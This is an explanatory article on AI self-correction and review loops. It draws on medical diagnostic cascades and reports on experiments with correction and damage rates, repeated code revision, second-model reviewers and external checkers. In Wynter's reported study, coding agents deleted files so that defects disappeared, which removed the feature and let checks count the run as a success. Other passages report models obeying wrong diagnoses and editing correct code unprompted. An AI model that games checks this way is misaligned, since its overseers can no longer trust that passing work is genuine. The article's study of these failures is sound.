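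Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which learned partly through reinforcement learning, often check and correct themselves before giving a first answer, so an additional check adds less. In a small test by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 pointed out the wrong claim every time, whichever label it appeared under. It got 95.4% of Tao and colleagues' math explanations right when it could see its earlier answer, and 95.7% when it answered afresh. Tie and colleagues found only marginal gains for reasoning models.

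But some models with this kind of training still benefit from checking their answers. In Zhang's tests, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs fixed 48.1% of its arithmetic errors and made 4.2% of its correct answers wrong, for a gain of 6.5 points. Tie and colleagues report larger gains, of up to 28 points, for models with further training in self-correction. However, they compare four different models with a single baseline, so we can't separate the effect of the training from differences between the models.

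Most of the evidence about causes comes from models released between 2023 and 2025, and results for newer models are mixed. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 each lost about a point or less on Tao and colleagues' math explanations. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite improved on all seven of Stav and colleagues' tests, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved on all four it was given, mostly by small amounts. In the SIRIS test of computer design, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected three times as many choices as it spoiled, but it could also open files it had not read before. None of these experiments includes the flagship models released in autumn 2026.

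## What happens when work is checked and changed again and again?

If the rates at which a reviewer corrects wrong outputs and spoils right ones stay the same from round to round, repeated review moves accuracy toward the reviewer's break-even point, where the reviewer spoils as many outputs as it corrects. A system that starts above that point gets worse with each round. Medicine has a related problem, in which one test leads to another until a patient with nothing seriously wrong has had a risky procedure.

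### The diagnostic cascade

*When Numbers Lie*, a case report, describes a patient whose blood test wrongly showed a dangerously low level of hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. A real drop of that size can mean severe internal bleeding, so the doctors gave a transfusion and urgently passed a camera into the patient's stomach. They found nothing wrong. The report defends each decision as reasonable at the time because missing a bleed would have been so dangerous. It recommends that laboratories automatically repeat a critical result that doesn't fit the patient's condition.

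Mold and Stein described chains like this in 1986 and called them the cascade effect. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Value Prostate-Specific Antigen Test for Prostate Cancer Screening*, quote a definition of a cascade as a process that, "once started, proceeds stepwise to its full, seemingly inevitable, conclusion". A cascade often starts with an incidental finding, an abnormality unrelated to the reason for the test. The doctor orders another test to identify it, and that test may lead to a biopsy, an operation or a further finding.

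An invented example shows why it is hard to stop partway. Suppose 1,000 people have a spot on a scan, and 20 of the spots are cancer. A 2% risk seems to justify a second scan, which clears 600 people and leaves 400 in doubt, including all 20 with cancer. The risk for those 400 is now 5%, so a biopsy seems even more justified than the second scan did. All 400 have one, including 380 people without cancer.

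If the benefits of each step outweighed its downsides, including those of any later steps it might lead to, the whole chain would be worthwhile. The chain can do more harm than good when doctors consider only the downsides of the next step, or continue for reasons other than the patient's health.

Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019) asked about those reasons in *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*. They sent a questionnaire to 991 US internists, doctors who specialize in adult medicine, and analyzed 376 replies. Doctors who had followed up their most recent incidental finding could give more than one reason. Of these doctors, 59% said the finding had seemed clinically important, but 44% said they were following local or professional norms, 31% were worried about being sued, and 20% said the patient had asked for follow-up. Over half knew of no guideline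 for what to do next.

Almost all the doctors had seen cascades that found nothing important (94%) and cascades that found something important (91%). More doctors saw fruitless cascades at least monthly (31%) than useful ones (15%). Most doctors (87%) said cascades had harmed their patients, usually through worry, the burden of treatment or expense. About 16% reported physical harm.

These figures show how many doctors have seen a cascade, not how often a test starts one. They also depend on memory, and doctors with a bad experience may have been more likely to reply. Cascades can also stop early. *A Just Standard* (Graham, Hallowell and Savulescu, 2021) cites a study in which 63% of research volunteers advised to see a doctor about a finding did so, and 38% of those had more tests, which is only about a quarter of everyone advised.

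### Follow-on care against a comparison group

Kim and colleagues used insurance records to track the care that followed a prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test, a blood test for signs of prostate cancer. US guidelines advise against routine PSA screening for men aged 70 or over, but 384,058 of the 995,442 older men in the study had it. Of those who did, 63% had at least one follow-up service. Half had another PSA test, 5.5% had a biopsy, and 2.4% had their prostate removed. For every dollar spent on the first test, insurers and patients spent about six more on follow-up.

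The study counted any later PSA test as follow-up, so some may have been routine repeats rather than responses to a worrying result. The researchers also compared the screened men's overall care with that of men who had seen a doctor but not had the test, weighting the two groups to make them similar in age, health and previous use of care. Over the next year, spending rose by $5,980 per man in the screened group and $6,290 in the unscreened group. The number of visits per man also rose by about one less in the screened group.

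The test led to more prostate care, but the study found no sign that it raised overall spending. Kim and colleagues suggest that too few men had expensive treatment to affect the average, or that the screened men were healthier in ways the records didn't capture. Either way, adding up all the care that follows a test can overstate how much the test caused, since some of it would have happened anyway.

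Other routine tests can also start cascades. *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing* linked further laboratory tests, imaging and procedures to the electrocardiograms and urine tests that older Americans had at annual wellness visits.

### Looking harder at healthy people

UK Biobank, a large research project, tested two ways of looking for incidental findings in volunteers' scans. Radiologists reviewed every scan from the first 1,000 people. Separately, the radiographers who took the scans flagged anything that looked serious, and a radiologist decided which flags to act on. *Impact of detecting potentially serious incidental findings during multi-modal imaging* followed the people with findings for up to six months to see what doctors eventually diagnosed.

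| | Full radiologist review | Radiographer flagging |
|---|---|---|
| People told of a possible serious finding | 179 | 18 |
| Serious condition confirmed | 21 | 5 |
| False positives | 158 | 13 |
| False positives per serious condition | 7.5 | 2.6 |

Full review found 16 more serious conditions than flagging but also produced 145 more false positives, about nine for each additional condition. Flagging avoided a false alarm for most people but missed three-quarters of the serious conditions that full review found. These figures don't include conditions that both methods missed.

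About 90% of the people with findings had further clinical assessment. About as many invasive procedures were done on people whose final diagnosis was not serious as on people whose diagnosis was serious. Graham and colleagues report that many participants described effects on their emotional well-being, finances or work, and that most of these people turned out to have nothing serious.

Even a correct diagnosis may not help, because some of these conditions might never have caused symptoms and treatment carries its own risks. For unburst brain aneurysms (bulges in an artery), Graham and colleagues report rates of bad outcomes, including death, of 8.8% for one standard treatment and 17.8% for another. If we count only the diagnoses where treatment helps, full review produces more than nine false positives for each extra diagnosis.

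UK Biobank designed its imaging project, which aims to scan 100,000 people, around flagging. *The UK Biobank imaging enhancement of 100,000 participants* explains that participants consent on the understanding that nobody will routinely check their scans for disease. At the rates in the trial, full review of 100,000 people would find about 2,100 serious conditions and raise 15,800 false alarms, while flagging would find 500 and raise 1,300. The better choice depends on how one weighs missed conditions against false alarms, as with a second reader in breast screening.

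### Repeating an AI review

In an AI review loop, any correct answer can become wrong in any round. Suppose the correction rate *c* and damage rate *d* stay the same throughout. If accuracy is *p* before a round, then after it:

new accuracy = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

Accuracy stops changing at the single-round break-even accuracy, *c*/(*c* + *d*), where the reviewer spoils as many answers as it fixes. Each round multiplies the distance from that level by 1 − *c* − *d*, so after *t* rounds:

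accuracy = *L* + (1 − *c* − *d*)^*t* × (*p*₀ − *L*)

Here *p*₀ is the initial accuracy and *L* is *c*/(*c* + *d*). With the earlier correction rate of 40% and damage rate of 5%, *L* is 88.9%, and each round removes 45% of the remaining gap between accuracy and *L*.

| Rounds of review | System starting at 95% | System starting at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 92.3% | 78.5% |
| 2 | 90.7% | 83.2% |
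| 3 | 89.9% | 85.7% |
| 5 | 89.2% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 88.9% | 88.8% |

After ten rounds, the better system has lost almost all of its advantage in accuracy, because final accuracy depends only on the reviewer's rates.

Individual answers can also keep changing while accuracy stays steady. At 88.9% accuracy, a set of 10,000 outputs has about 8,889 correct answers and 1,111 wrong ones. The next round spoils 444 of the correct answers and fixes 444 of the wrong ones. Someone who watched only the accuracy would think the loop had finished, although nearly 9% of the outputs were still switching between right and wrong each round.

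### Testing the constant-rate theory

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* derives the same formula and compares it with five rounds of self-correction on a selection of tasks and models. The researchers used the rates measured in the first round to predict the accuracy curve, and actual accuracy followed it closely.

They also set Llama3-8B's initial accuracy at levels from 0% to 100%, in steps of 20 points, by choosing which answers it reviewed. Its accuracy converged to the same level in every case. When they asked the model "Are you sure?" about its answers to grade-school math problems, its accuracy fell round by round toward a limit below where it had started. When an answer key protected every correct answer from being changed, accuracy rose toward 100%.

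The theory depends on the rates staying constant, but the paper reports a direct check of this for only one model, Llama3-8B, whose rates were nearly constant across rounds. The model saw only its latest answer each time, which makes constant rates more plausible than they would be in a long conversation.

But we should expect the rates to change, because a reviewer fixes the easy errors first and leaves the harder ones. Suppose that of 100 wrong answers, 50 are slips that the reviewer fixes 70% of the time, and 50 are deeper errors that it fixes 10% of the time. The first round fixes 40 of the 100, leaving 15 slips and 45 deeper errors. The next round fixes only 15 of those 60, or 25%. The damage rate may also fall, because the reviewer damages the most fragile correct answers first. If the correction rate falls faster than the damage rate, the loop will end up less accurate than you would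 predict from the first round.

### Fixing programs that already work

In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) ran a loop for much longer, up to 100 rounds in some runs. They used 20 competitive programming problems, each with 40 human-written C++ programs, some correct and some not. They told a model that the program might or might not contain bugs and asked it to fix any it found. The revised program became the input for the next round. Hidden tests determined whether each version was correct, but the model never saw the results.

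In one format, the model rewrote the whole file, and in the other, it picked the most important bug and replaced only the relevant lines. The table gives average rates per round when the models always chose their most likely output, so the same program always led to the same revision.

| Model and format | Programs that started correct: correction / damage | Programs that started wrong: correction / damage |
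|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one edit | 6.2% / 29.3% | 2.3% / 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | 4.0% / 16.5% | 10.1% / 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one edit | 4.1% / 42.4% | 0.4% / 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole file | 1.6% / 9.9% | 1.9% / 6.3% |

(A program that started correct can have a correction rate because a later round may repair the damage from an earlier one.)

The damage rate is higher than the repair rate in every case but one. When Gemini rewrote whole files that had started wrong, it fixed 10.1% of wrong versions per round and spoiled 7.3% of correct ones. The paper's abstract says that repair was less common than damage and doesn't mention this exception. Editing a few lines at a time did far more damage than rewriting the whole file. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a full rewrite lets the model keep the program's logic consistent, whereas a local edit may need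 further edits elsewhere to work.

These results also suggest that the starting point matters. For Gemini's whole-file edits, the rates from programs that started correct imply a long-run accuracy of about 20%, while those from programs that started wrong imply 58%. If the rates were constant, the two figures would be the same. They may differ because the model was worse at recognizing errors it had introduced than errors in the original human code.

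When the models always produced their most likely output, any return to an earlier version made the loop repeat forever. In one example, Gemini changed a formula for the length of a piece of text from *l* − *k* + 1 to *l* − *k*, then changed it back in the next round with an equally confident explanation. Some of these cycles alternated between a correct program and a wrong one, so the final result depended on which round was last.

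Cycles were longer and more common with single edits. Some loops stopped changing the program. In some of these, the model still reported a bug, but it replaced the lines it had flagged with identical ones or tried to replace lines that weren't in the program.

The researchers also found a pattern in Qwen's internal activity that was associated with judging code to be buggy. When they weakened this pattern, the model stopped editing, which preserved all the correct programs but fixed none of the wrong ones. As with the two methods at UK Biobank, making the reviewer less likely to flag problems prevented false alarms but also made it miss real problems.

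The experiment probably overstates the danger for most uses of coding tools. Both models are small by current standards, and neither was told what the program was supposed to do. A reviewer can spot a crash or a typing error without knowing the program's purpose, but often can't tell whether a formula is right. The models also had no record of earlier changes. A reviewer that could see it had just changed *l* − *k* + 1 to *l* − *k* might be less likely to change it back.

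### Finding a correct patch and losing it

A model that revises its work repeatedly can still break a correct program, even when it receives test results, the information that Wang-Lin and colleagues withheld. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) gave 30 faulty Python functions to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and made it revise each one three times, even if an earlier revision had already worked. In one version of the experiment, the model received an up-to-date report of any failed tests before each revision. The counts below, calculated from the published percentages, cover five runs on each function.

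| Of 150 runs | After 1 revision | After 2 revisions | After 3 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct now | 123 (82.0%) | 101 (67.3%) | 104 (69.3%) |
| Correct at some point so far | 123 (82.0%) | 127 (84.7%) | 128 (85.3%) |

By the end, 24 runs (16%) had produced a correct program and then lost it. The second row can only rise, so judging the loop by whether it ever found a correct answer would make more revisions always seem to help. When the model got only a pass or fail result instead of a detailed report, it started more slowly, at 70.0%, but lost a correct program in only 8% of runs and finished slightly ahead, at 72.0%.

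The first revision fixed 82% of the faulty programs, but the second fixed only four of the remaining 27, or 15%. The second revision also broke 26 of the 123 correct programs. If it had broken that many but still fixed 82% of the faulty ones, accuracy would have been about 79%, 12 points higher than it was.

Much of the damage probably came from forcing the model to revise. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues gave the same model 135 correct programs with up-to-date reports and allowed it to return the code unchanged. No program failed because of a bad edit. The researchers' software counted five as failures because the model replied that it was done but included no code.

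Test results can also do harm if they describe an earlier version of the program. One function was supposed to shift letters by four places in the alphabet, but the faulty version shifted them by 12. After the model had fixed the function, the researchers showed it the old failure report as if it described the current code. The model changed the shift back to 12 in all five runs. The doctors in the hemoglobin case made a similar mistake when they acted on a result that didn't describe their patient.

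A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, was more vulnerable to outdated reports. It broke 34 of 135 correct programs when given them, compared with four when the reports were current. The outdated content may not explain all of the difference, because the model also broke 17 when given neutral text of about the same length. The smaller model broke 12 with outdated reports, which was not significantly more than with current ones.

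### Following a wrong diagnosis

A loop can also go wrong because a person or another model keeps giving it bad advice. Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, gave five models 538 faulty Python programs, once with an instruction that identified the bug and once with one that confidently pointed to the wrong part of the code.

| Model | Fixed with the right instruction | Fixed with the wrong instruction |
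|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90% | 66% |
| GLM-5 | 87% | 56% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 74% | 58% |

When the researchers asked the models separately whether the wrong instructions identified the real bug, the models mostly answered correctly that the instructions did not. As with many of the self-checks described earlier, a model that could detect an error didn't necessarily act on it. Still, every model fixed more than half the programs despite the bad advice, so the paper's term for this behavior, "blind obedience", is too strong.

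Jaiswal and colleagues then gave the models up to five more rounds of misleading advice on the programs that a wrong instruction had made worse. Another model wrote each new instruction after seeing the latest code but not the test results. The model doing the repairs could see an example of a failed test, but it became no more likely to recover from the bad advice in later rounds.

In one of Qwen3-Coder's runs, the successive versions passed 25, 90, 90, 90, 13 and 90 of the 103 tests. The model never found the original bug. After the misleading advice stopped, the models tried to repair the damaged programs on their own for up to five more rounds, but most of the programs remained broken.

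That last result sounds worse than it is, because each stage kept only the failures from the one before. The model had already failed many times to fix the programs left at the end, so it's not surprising that it usually failed again. The paper also concludes that longer reasoning doesn't help, but its experiments limited each response to 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and several models reached that limit before writing any code.

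All the programs started out wrong, so the study can't provide a damage rate for correct ones. It does show a harm that the damage rate misses. A program that fails a few tests and one that fails nearly all of them both count as wrong, so a loop can make wrong programs much worse without changing measured accuracy.

### How far the medical comparison goes

Diagnostic cascades and AI review loops lack a natural stopping point. A doctor can nearly always order another test, and a model asked to find a bug can nearly always suggest one. The person or program choosing the next step often has little reason to consider the downsides of the whole process so far or where it will lead.

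Medical follow-up adds evidence that an AI loop may lack. A biopsy provides information the scan did not, and at UK Biobank, follow-up eventually separated the 21 people with serious conditions from the 158 without. Most of the harm came from what people went through to get a correct answer. An AI loop without tests or other new information may never reach a correct answer, and its main harm is that the answer itself becomes wrong.

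Medical cascades also involve fewer people at each step. Half the men in Kim and colleagues' study had another PSA test, but only about one in 18 had a biopsy and one in 42 had the prostate removed. The AI loops in these experiments sent nearly every output back for another round, including the correct ones. A medical programme that worked the same way would keep testing people after it had cleared them, and each new test could raise a false alarm.

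An AI system can restore an earlier draft, whereas a surgeon cannot undo an operation. But this advantage depends on someone having saved the draft and being able to tell that it was better than the later ones. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a test could identify the correct program before the next revision spoiled it. Without such a test, the correct version might still be on file, but nobody would know which one it was. The advantage also disappears once someone has acted on the output, for instance by releasing the faulty code or giving a patient the wrong drug.

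## Does a second model or an outside test make a better reviewer?

An outside test is usually the better reviewer if it is correct and the model can act on the result. A second model helps most when it has information the first one lacks, and it can do a lot of harm when it is the weaker of the two.

A reviewer can add a fresh view of the work, different knowledge, or external evidence, and many add more than one. For instance, a second model starts without the first model's reasoning and also has different knowledge, so we can't tell from its success which of the two mattered.

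### A fresh view

The easiest way to get a fresh view is to open a new session with the same model and give it only the finished work. This leaves out the earlier conversation, which might otherwise lead the model to approve what it wrote. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review*, using Claude Opus 4.6 and ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts that the model had written. Each piece contained five planted errors, 150 in all. For example, a function for counting business days treated Saturdays as working days.

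The same model then looked for errors under four conditions. In the table, the combined score (F1) is high only when both percentages before it are high.

| Where the review took place | Problems reported per piece | Share matching a planted error | Share of planted errors found | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session, finished work only | 4.5 | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6 |
| New session, with the original request | 4.3 | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8 |
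| Same session | 5.6 | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1 |
| Same session, second review | 5.5 | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7 |

The new session clearly beat only the second review in the same session. Its small lead over a single review in the same session could easily be due to chance. The first version of the paper claimed an advantage over all three alternatives, but Song later excluded one run of the same-session reviews. In that run, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song could not confirm that they were the model's unedited output. Scores also varied a lot between runs, from 37.2 to 23.7 for the new session that saw only the finished work.

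Even the remaining result may not be due to the fresh view alone, because the model reviewed in Korean in the old session and in English in the new one. The errors were also planted, and a fresh view may help less with mistakes that models make on their own. In Tsui's experiments, models rarely caught such mistakes, even when they appeared to be someone else's.

Song measured how well the model found errors. Every piece contained errors and nobody scored a revised version, so the study doesn't show whether the work improved, and it gives neither a correction rate nor a damage rate. About two-thirds of the problems the model reported in the new session matched no planted error. Some may have been real faults that the model introduced while writing the piece, but acting on the rest could have made correct work wrong.

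Song also used new sessions to check the paper itself. One found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that contradicted the tables. A later session focused on the references and found that 7 of the 15 had invented or incorrect author names. The earlier session was also new to the paper but had focused on the numbers, logic and structure, so what a reviewer looks for may matter more than whether it has seen the work before.

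### Different knowledge

Reitich tested two small open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, on 500 computer-generated arithmetic problems. One model wrote a worked solution, and the other then solved the same problem with that solution in its input. The second model wasn't asked to criticize the solution, so this was a second attempt with advice rather than a review in the usual sense.

| | Llama 3.2, shown Mistral's solution | Mistral, shown Llama 3.2's solution |
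|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 83.8% | 34.6% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 32 of 81 (40%) | 263 of 327 (80%) |
| Correct answers spoiled | 114 of 419 (27%) | 10 of 173 (6%) |
| Accuracy with the other's solution | 67.4% | 85.2% |

The weaker model's solutions helped Llama with some of its errors. But Llama's accuracy started well above the break-even point of about 59% that these rates imply, and it fell 16 points. Mistral's accuracy started far below its break-even point of 93% and rose 51 points.

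Most of Mistral's gain came from access to a better model's work. Llama alone scored 83.8%, within two points of the combined result, so anyone who had both models could have done nearly as well by using Llama's answers.

A second experiment by Reitich measured damage to programs. Llama 3.2 wrote programs for 960 short Python tasks, and 357 of them passed their tests. When Reitich asked Llama to revise those 357, it broke 28. When Llama was also given material that Mistral had written for the task, which Reitich calls a helper artifact, it broke 100. Of those 100, 83 had still worked after the revision without the artifact. Only 11 programs broke without the artifact but still worked with it. Since Llama revised only programs that already worked, the experiment can't show whether the artifact would have helped with the 603 that failed.

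*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a weak model's comments can improve a strong model's answers, although the evidence so far suggests that a weak model shouldn't review a strong one. In the study, a strong model answered a question, a weak model commented on the answer, and the strong model revised it. With comments from a model about a quarter of its size, Microsoft's Phi-4 improved from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which tests whether a reply follows instructions, and from 50.5% to 52.0% on graduate-level science questions. On 60 competition math problems, the stronger model's score rose from 43 to 45 after it received comments from a critic that could solve only 40% of the problems by itself.

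The weak model contributed something different in each case. Mistral gave Llama a complete solution with an answer, and on its own Mistral was wrong about two-thirds of the time. Jin and colleagues' critic only had to suggest a direction for the revision, such as a missing condition or a special case to check. A strong model can copy a wrong answer, but it has to use its own knowledge to act on a general comment. This is a plausible explanation for the different results, but neither experiment tests it, because the two also used different models, tasks and instructions.

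Nor do Jin and colleagues show how much of the gain came from the comments. They didn't have the strong model revise its answers with no comment at all, and results from deliberately bad comments suggest that a second attempt alone may have helped. For each task, the researchers looked for a comment that had been followed by a change from a right answer to a wrong one, then reused it on other answers to the same task. They gave the model four attempts and counted a success if any of them was right:

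| At least one success in four attempts | Science questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 74.8% | 72.3% |
| Comment written for each answer | 77.3% | 84.6% |
| Comment chosen for having done harm | 68.2% | 81.6% |

On the science questions, the model did worse with bad comments than with no review. On the instruction-following task, it gained nine points even after bad comments, most of what it gained after ordinary ones. It probably improved mainly because it had another chance to read the instructions. Counting a success whenever any of four answers is right also hides damage, because a review can spoil one answer without lowering the score if another is right.

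### When reviewers share the same mistakes

A second model can be as capable as the first and still miss most of the first model's errors. Suppose an author model and a reviewer model would each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the reviewer would correctly answer about 90 of the 100 questions the author got wrong. If they tend to fail on the same questions, the reviewer might correctly answer only 40 of them.

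The overlap also reduces damage. A reviewer with independent errors would disagree with 90 of the author's 900 correct answers, but the one with overlapping errors would disagree with only 40. If the reviewer's answer always replaced the author's, accuracy would stay at 90% in both cases. Independence helps when someone can find out who is right. Settling every disagreement correctly would raise accuracy to 99% with the independent reviewer, but only to 94% with the other.

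Different models make some of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated, even when the models had different designs and came from different companies.

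Part of the overlap exists because some questions are hard for every model. Zinner (2026) compared models on 27,842 questions in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, a report from a small research outfit. The typical agreement between models, corrected for chance, was 0.50, but after Zinner adjusted for the difficulty of each question, the remaining correlation was about zero. This weakens the idea that models share errors because they all learned the same falsehoods. A second model may still miss the first one's errors, though, because a question that is too hard for the model that wrote the answer will often be too hard for the reviewer too.

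Adding more models to a review panel can help less than expected when the models make similar errors. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei et al., 2026) compared reviews by eight models from different families with the original human reviews of 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences. Individually, the models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as well as other humans' scores did. But the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans', and all eight models together were only as good at scoring as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. Together, they also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that humans had raised.

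A standard formula for averages explains how eight reviewers can be worth so few. If *n* equally good reviewers have errors with a correlation of ρ (0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones), their average score is as accurate as that of this many independent reviewers:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, eight reviewers are worth about 2.6 independent ones, and a hundred are worth only 3.3. Adding reviewers soon stops helping, however many there are. (The correlation in Wei and colleagues' panel can't be worked out from this formula, because they compared it with human reviewers, whose own errors also overlap.)

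After the models read one another's reviews, their scores moved closer together but not closer to the human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). Wei and colleagues also tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity, but none made the reviewers' judgments independent while also improving the panel's scores.

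Nine models then acted as the official who makes the final decision. All nine disagreed with the conference's real decision on 11.2% of papers when they read the AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human ones. That comparison favors the human reviews, since the conferences had used those reviews to reach their decisions. The study also uses human judgment as the standard, and its main count of missed weaknesses excludes problems that only the models noticed.

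A single AI review may still be very good, whatever the value of adding seven more. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI reviews of journal articles were better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct.

Models that share blind spots can still differ greatly in how strict they are. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (2026), four models reviewed 200 articles that leading journals had already published. One recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another for all of them. When the researchers planted a serious flaw in each article, the models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. Published articles can have real faults, so a harsh review was not necessarily a false alarm. But a reviewer that objects to every article doesn't help an editor tell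 good articles from bad ones. Two models may therefore disagree because one is stricter rather than because their knowledge differs.

Disagreement can also prompt a model to change its answer without helping it find a better one. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) had three copies of the same model debate a question over five rounds, or had one copy review its own answer. Across 14 combinations of model, task and method, 53% to 94% of the changed answers were wrong. The five models were older or small, such as GPT-4.1 and a one-billion-parameter version of Llama.

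Most of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another, which doesn't affect accuracy, so these figures are not damage rates. On competition math, 84% of GPT-4.1's new answers were wrong, yet its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2% because it was mainly changing answers that were already wrong. The paper reports that under 2% of all changes were to correct answers. That is hard to reconcile with the nine-point fall in accuracy it reports for the smallest model, unless many of that model's later answers were unreadable. Nilayam and colleagues also count any change of answer as detecting an error, although the model may have solved the problem again and got a different result.

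### Checking against a recording

External evidence helped in the dictation study by Kudryavtsev and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Flash spoiled far fewer of its own correct drafts when it had the recording, both on the medical dictation and on two sets of Russian speech. In the larger Russian set, which was computer-generated speech, the share of correct drafts it spoiled fell from 32% to 3%.

Gemini made fewer useful corrections to its own drafts when it had the recording. But when it checked transcripts from a separate speech recognition program, it did less damage and made more corrections with the recording than without it. In medical dictation, the program had written "see you soon" where the speaker said "seizure", and Gemini corrected this only when it had the recording. The program had also misspelled the skin medicine oxiconazole as "oxyconosol". Gemini restored the right name with the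 recording, but without it wrote "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller.

The researchers suggest that a recording adds little new information when a model reviews its own draft, because the model already used the recording to write it, but is new evidence about another program's transcript. That would explain the difference in corrections. But the text-only instructions for the program's transcripts didn't allow adding or deleting words, which ruled out changing "see you soon" to "seizure". Part of the rise in corrections may therefore be due to looser rules. Gemini may also have ignored the draft and transcribed the recording from scratch.

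Other models didn't benefit from the recording in the same way. Voxtral, an open model that rarely edited anything, didn't consistently do less damage when it had the recording. OpenAI's GPT Audio made the program's transcripts worse in two of the three collections even with the recording, introducing errors into 21% and 31% of the transcripts that had been correct.

### Checking against a project's rules

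Software projects often have rules that nobody could work out from the code. For example, a rule may forbid one part of a program from using another, or require a test for every new command. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) examined whether AI coding agents repair violations of such rules better when a separate checking program points them out. Wynter planted defects in 25 of 30 proposed changes to ten open-source projects and left the other five correct.

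Three Claude models of different sizes worked on each change five times alone, with instructions to review it and fix any problems. They worked on it another five times with the checker's findings, which gave each violation's location and the goal of the repair but not the repair itself. A run counted as a success only if all the defects were gone, the code compiled and the new feature was still there.

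| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings | Removed the feature alone | Removed the feature with findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 13 of 125 runs | 7 of 125 runs |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 31 of 125 runs | 2 of 125 runs |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 44 of 125 runs | 0 of 125 runs |

Without the checker, the largest model did no better than the medium one, so greater ability did not make up for missing information. The results by type of defect support this. Every model working alone fixed defects that were visible in the code, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name, in at least 14 of 15 runs. For defects that broke a rule about the project's structure or process, the models succeeded in only 5 to 19 of 45 runs alone, compared with 35 to 45 when given the checker's findings. The medium model with the checker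 also cost less per change than the largest model without it ($0.17 against $0.91).

The last two columns show how an agent can pass a test with the wrong repair. An agent can get rid of a defect by deleting the file that contains it, but this also removes a feature that someone wanted. The checker warned agents when they did this. After Wynter turned that warning off, Sonnet removed the feature in 29 runs, almost as many as when it worked alone, and Fable did so in 17. A score based only on whether the defect was gone would have counted all of these runs as successes.

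On the five changes with no defects, the agents working alone usually edited the code anyway. With the checker, which reported nothing to fix, they left the code unchanged. An unnecessary edit isn't always harmful, so this doesn't show how often the agents working alone damaged correct code, but leaving the code unchanged avoided that risk.

The results are probably close to the best case. Wynter's company makes the checker, which detected all 31 planted defects, while nine free tools together found eight. The agents given findings also knew exactly what to fix and could try again if problems remained. The checker also led to significantly better results than GitHub Copilot's AI code review on the same changes. This is the closest thing here to a direct comparison between a second AI reviewer and an outside check, but Copilot ran with its default settings, while the checker had the relevant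 rules.

### Correct feedback that a model can't use

Even perfect feedback helps only if the model can act on it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave 19 models writing tasks with requirements that a program could check exactly, such as a set number of words or a particular word in a particular position. After each draft, the program listed every requirement the text did not meet, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them all.

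Average success ranged from 17.4% for the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen3 to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%. Size did not explain all the differences. On tasks with an exact word count, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 79.4% of the time, while Qwen3 32B, which is four times as large, succeeded only 30.0% of the time. Llama kept a large lead over three other small models when they all revised identical drafts, so its advantage didn't come only from writing better first drafts.

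Some models hardly responded to the feedback. When the program asked one version of Qwen3 for anything from ten fewer words to twenty more, the typical change in length was zero. When models failed, they often returned to a draft they had already tried, as in the loops that alternated between two versions of a program.

For the strongest models, this problem has almost disappeared on simple requirements like these. The experiment stopped as soon as a draft met every requirement, so a model could never spoil a finished text. Like self-correction with an answer key, it measures how well a model can correct errors but not the risk that it will damage good work.

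### Tests that are wrong

A faulty test can damage correct work by giving a model a convincing reason to change it. This is a particular risk when models write the tests. One common method has a model write a simple, slow program for the same task and treats its outputs as the right answers. If that reference program has a bug, a correct program can fail the test, and the model will then try to fix the correct program.

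In *ExeCRE*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens and tried to prevent it. With GPT-5.2 on 182 programming problems, an existing self-correction method gave misleading feedback on correct code in an average of 113.2 cases. The method they propose reduced this to 14.0.

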